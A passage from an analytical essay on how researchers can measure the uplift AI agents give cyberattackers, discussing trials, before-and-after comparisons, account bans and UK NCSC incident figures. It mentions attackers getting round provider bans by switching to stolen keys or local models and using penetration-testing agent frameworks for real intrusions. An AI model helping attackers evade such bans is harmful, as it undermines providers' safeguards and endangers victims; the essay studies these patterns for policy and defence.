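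Researchers could make trials more realistic by basing them on recovered logs. They could take the tasks from an actual attack, rebuild the victim's systems in an isolated laboratory, and recruit people who resemble the attacker in skill. Half of them, chosen at random, would get the agent the attacker used, and the others would get a search engine and free hacking tools. The trial would estimate the typical uplift for people like the attacker on those tasks, though the attacker's own uplift could be higher or lower.

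### Before and after a release or a ban

Researchers who can't run a trial might compare attacks before and after the release of a new model, but other things change at the same time, as with the supposed surge after DeepSeek R1. A comparison group can help. Suppose attackers who adopt a new model go from ten attacks a month to 16, while similar attackers who don't adopt it go from ten to 14. Judging by the second group, other causes account for four of the six additional attacks, leaving two for the model.

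This calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new model. That assumption often fails, because an attacker planning a bigger campaign has a reason to look for a better tool. Researchers also have to know who used the model, and the attackers who hide their use best would be counted as non-users.

Account bans allow the reverse comparison, between an attacker's operations before and after losing access to a model. If the operations stop when a provider closes the account, the model may have been important to them. But many attackers can move to another account or model, as GTG-50020 did when it switched to stolen keys. A small drop in activity after a ban may therefore mean that the attacker replaced Claude easily, not that AI made little difference.

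Banning an attacker's account also doesn't disable what they have already built. In one case from the same report, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic acknowledges that closing the account disrupted further development but not the finished system, which ran on local models. Malware that a model helped to write would also keep working after a ban.

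A fall in attacks after a ban is also hard to attribute to the ban, because companies are most likely to notice attackers during unusually busy periods, and activity tends to fall after such a peak anyway. An unexpected service outage would be a better test, because its timing doesn't depend on what attackers are doing. A provider could check whether groups known to depend on its model attacked less during the outage, although most outages are probably too short to show much.

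### More attacks and more harm

In November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations deal with serious attacks, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attacks affected many sectors, with consequences ranging from outages to attackers gaining control of systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using agent frameworks originally made for authorized security tests. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

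The NCSC has a wider view of British incidents than a company that sees only its own customers, and it doesn't sell AI models, so its statement is good evidence that attackers were using agents more. However, the news accounts don't give the number of attacks or the size of the increase, so we can't tell whether the "marked rise" was from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 1,000.

The officials said that the frameworks gave attackers no new capability, but also that they contributed to "an uplift in capability". On Anthropic's three measures, they describe an uplift in speed and scale rather than depth. All of the weaknesses being exploited were already known. The officials compared the agents with human attackers who don't have them, and found the agents faster, more thorough, quicker to learn from failure and cheap to run in large numbers. This is a clearer baseline than "previously", but without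 measurements we can't tell how much faster or cheaper the attacks became.

The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. If agents set off alarms that a careful human intruder would avoid, a switch from people to agents will increase the number of reported attacks even if the true number stays the same.

Three weeks earlier, the agency had launched its annual report. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that technology companies were finding and fixing many more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later statement. Suppose there are 100 attacks a month and the number that use AI rises from 10 to 40. If the total stays at 100, attackers have changed their tools without attacking more often. If the total rises to 130,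 AI may have added 30 attacks, although something else could have caused the increase.

The agency handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Of these, 204 were nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. The totals don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, so they can't show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from other causes.

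In spring 2026, The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the weekly number of major incidents had stayed roughly the same since October. During those months, Anthropic was finding the highly automated operations that it described in its September report. If AI had greatly increased the number of serious attacks on Britain by then, we would expect the weekly figure to have risen. But better defenses could have hidden some of the increase, and a national total is too coarse to show a small one. The figure also predates the rise that the NCSC reported in November.

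However, most of the major incidents were now traced to foreign governments instead of criminals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* similarly reports over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organizations that support it in the year to May 2026, with about three-quarters linked to states. Governments attack one another for political and military reasons, so a rise in their attacks may have little to do with AI. The NCSC writes in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals, but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient.

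Harm may not rise in proportion to the number of attacks. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the potential payoff much the same, so attackers can go after targets that were previously not worth the effort. Suppose attempts double from 1,000 to 2,000, but the success rate falls from 5% to 3% and the average loss from $100,000 to $80,000, because the additional attacks are cruder and the new victims smaller. Break-ins would rise from 50 to 60, but total losses would fall from $5 million to $4.8 million. Losses could also rise faster than attacks, for example if agents helped criminals steal more from each victim.

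Even an increase in outages can have causes other than attacks. Johnson mentions American outages that seem to have come partly from the rush to install fixes for vulnerabilities that AI had found. Counting those outages as attacks would exaggerate how much attackers had gained from AI.

Defenders use AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out this offsetting uplift. David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable enough. If defenders later catch up, national losses could fall even though every attacker still does better with AI than without it.
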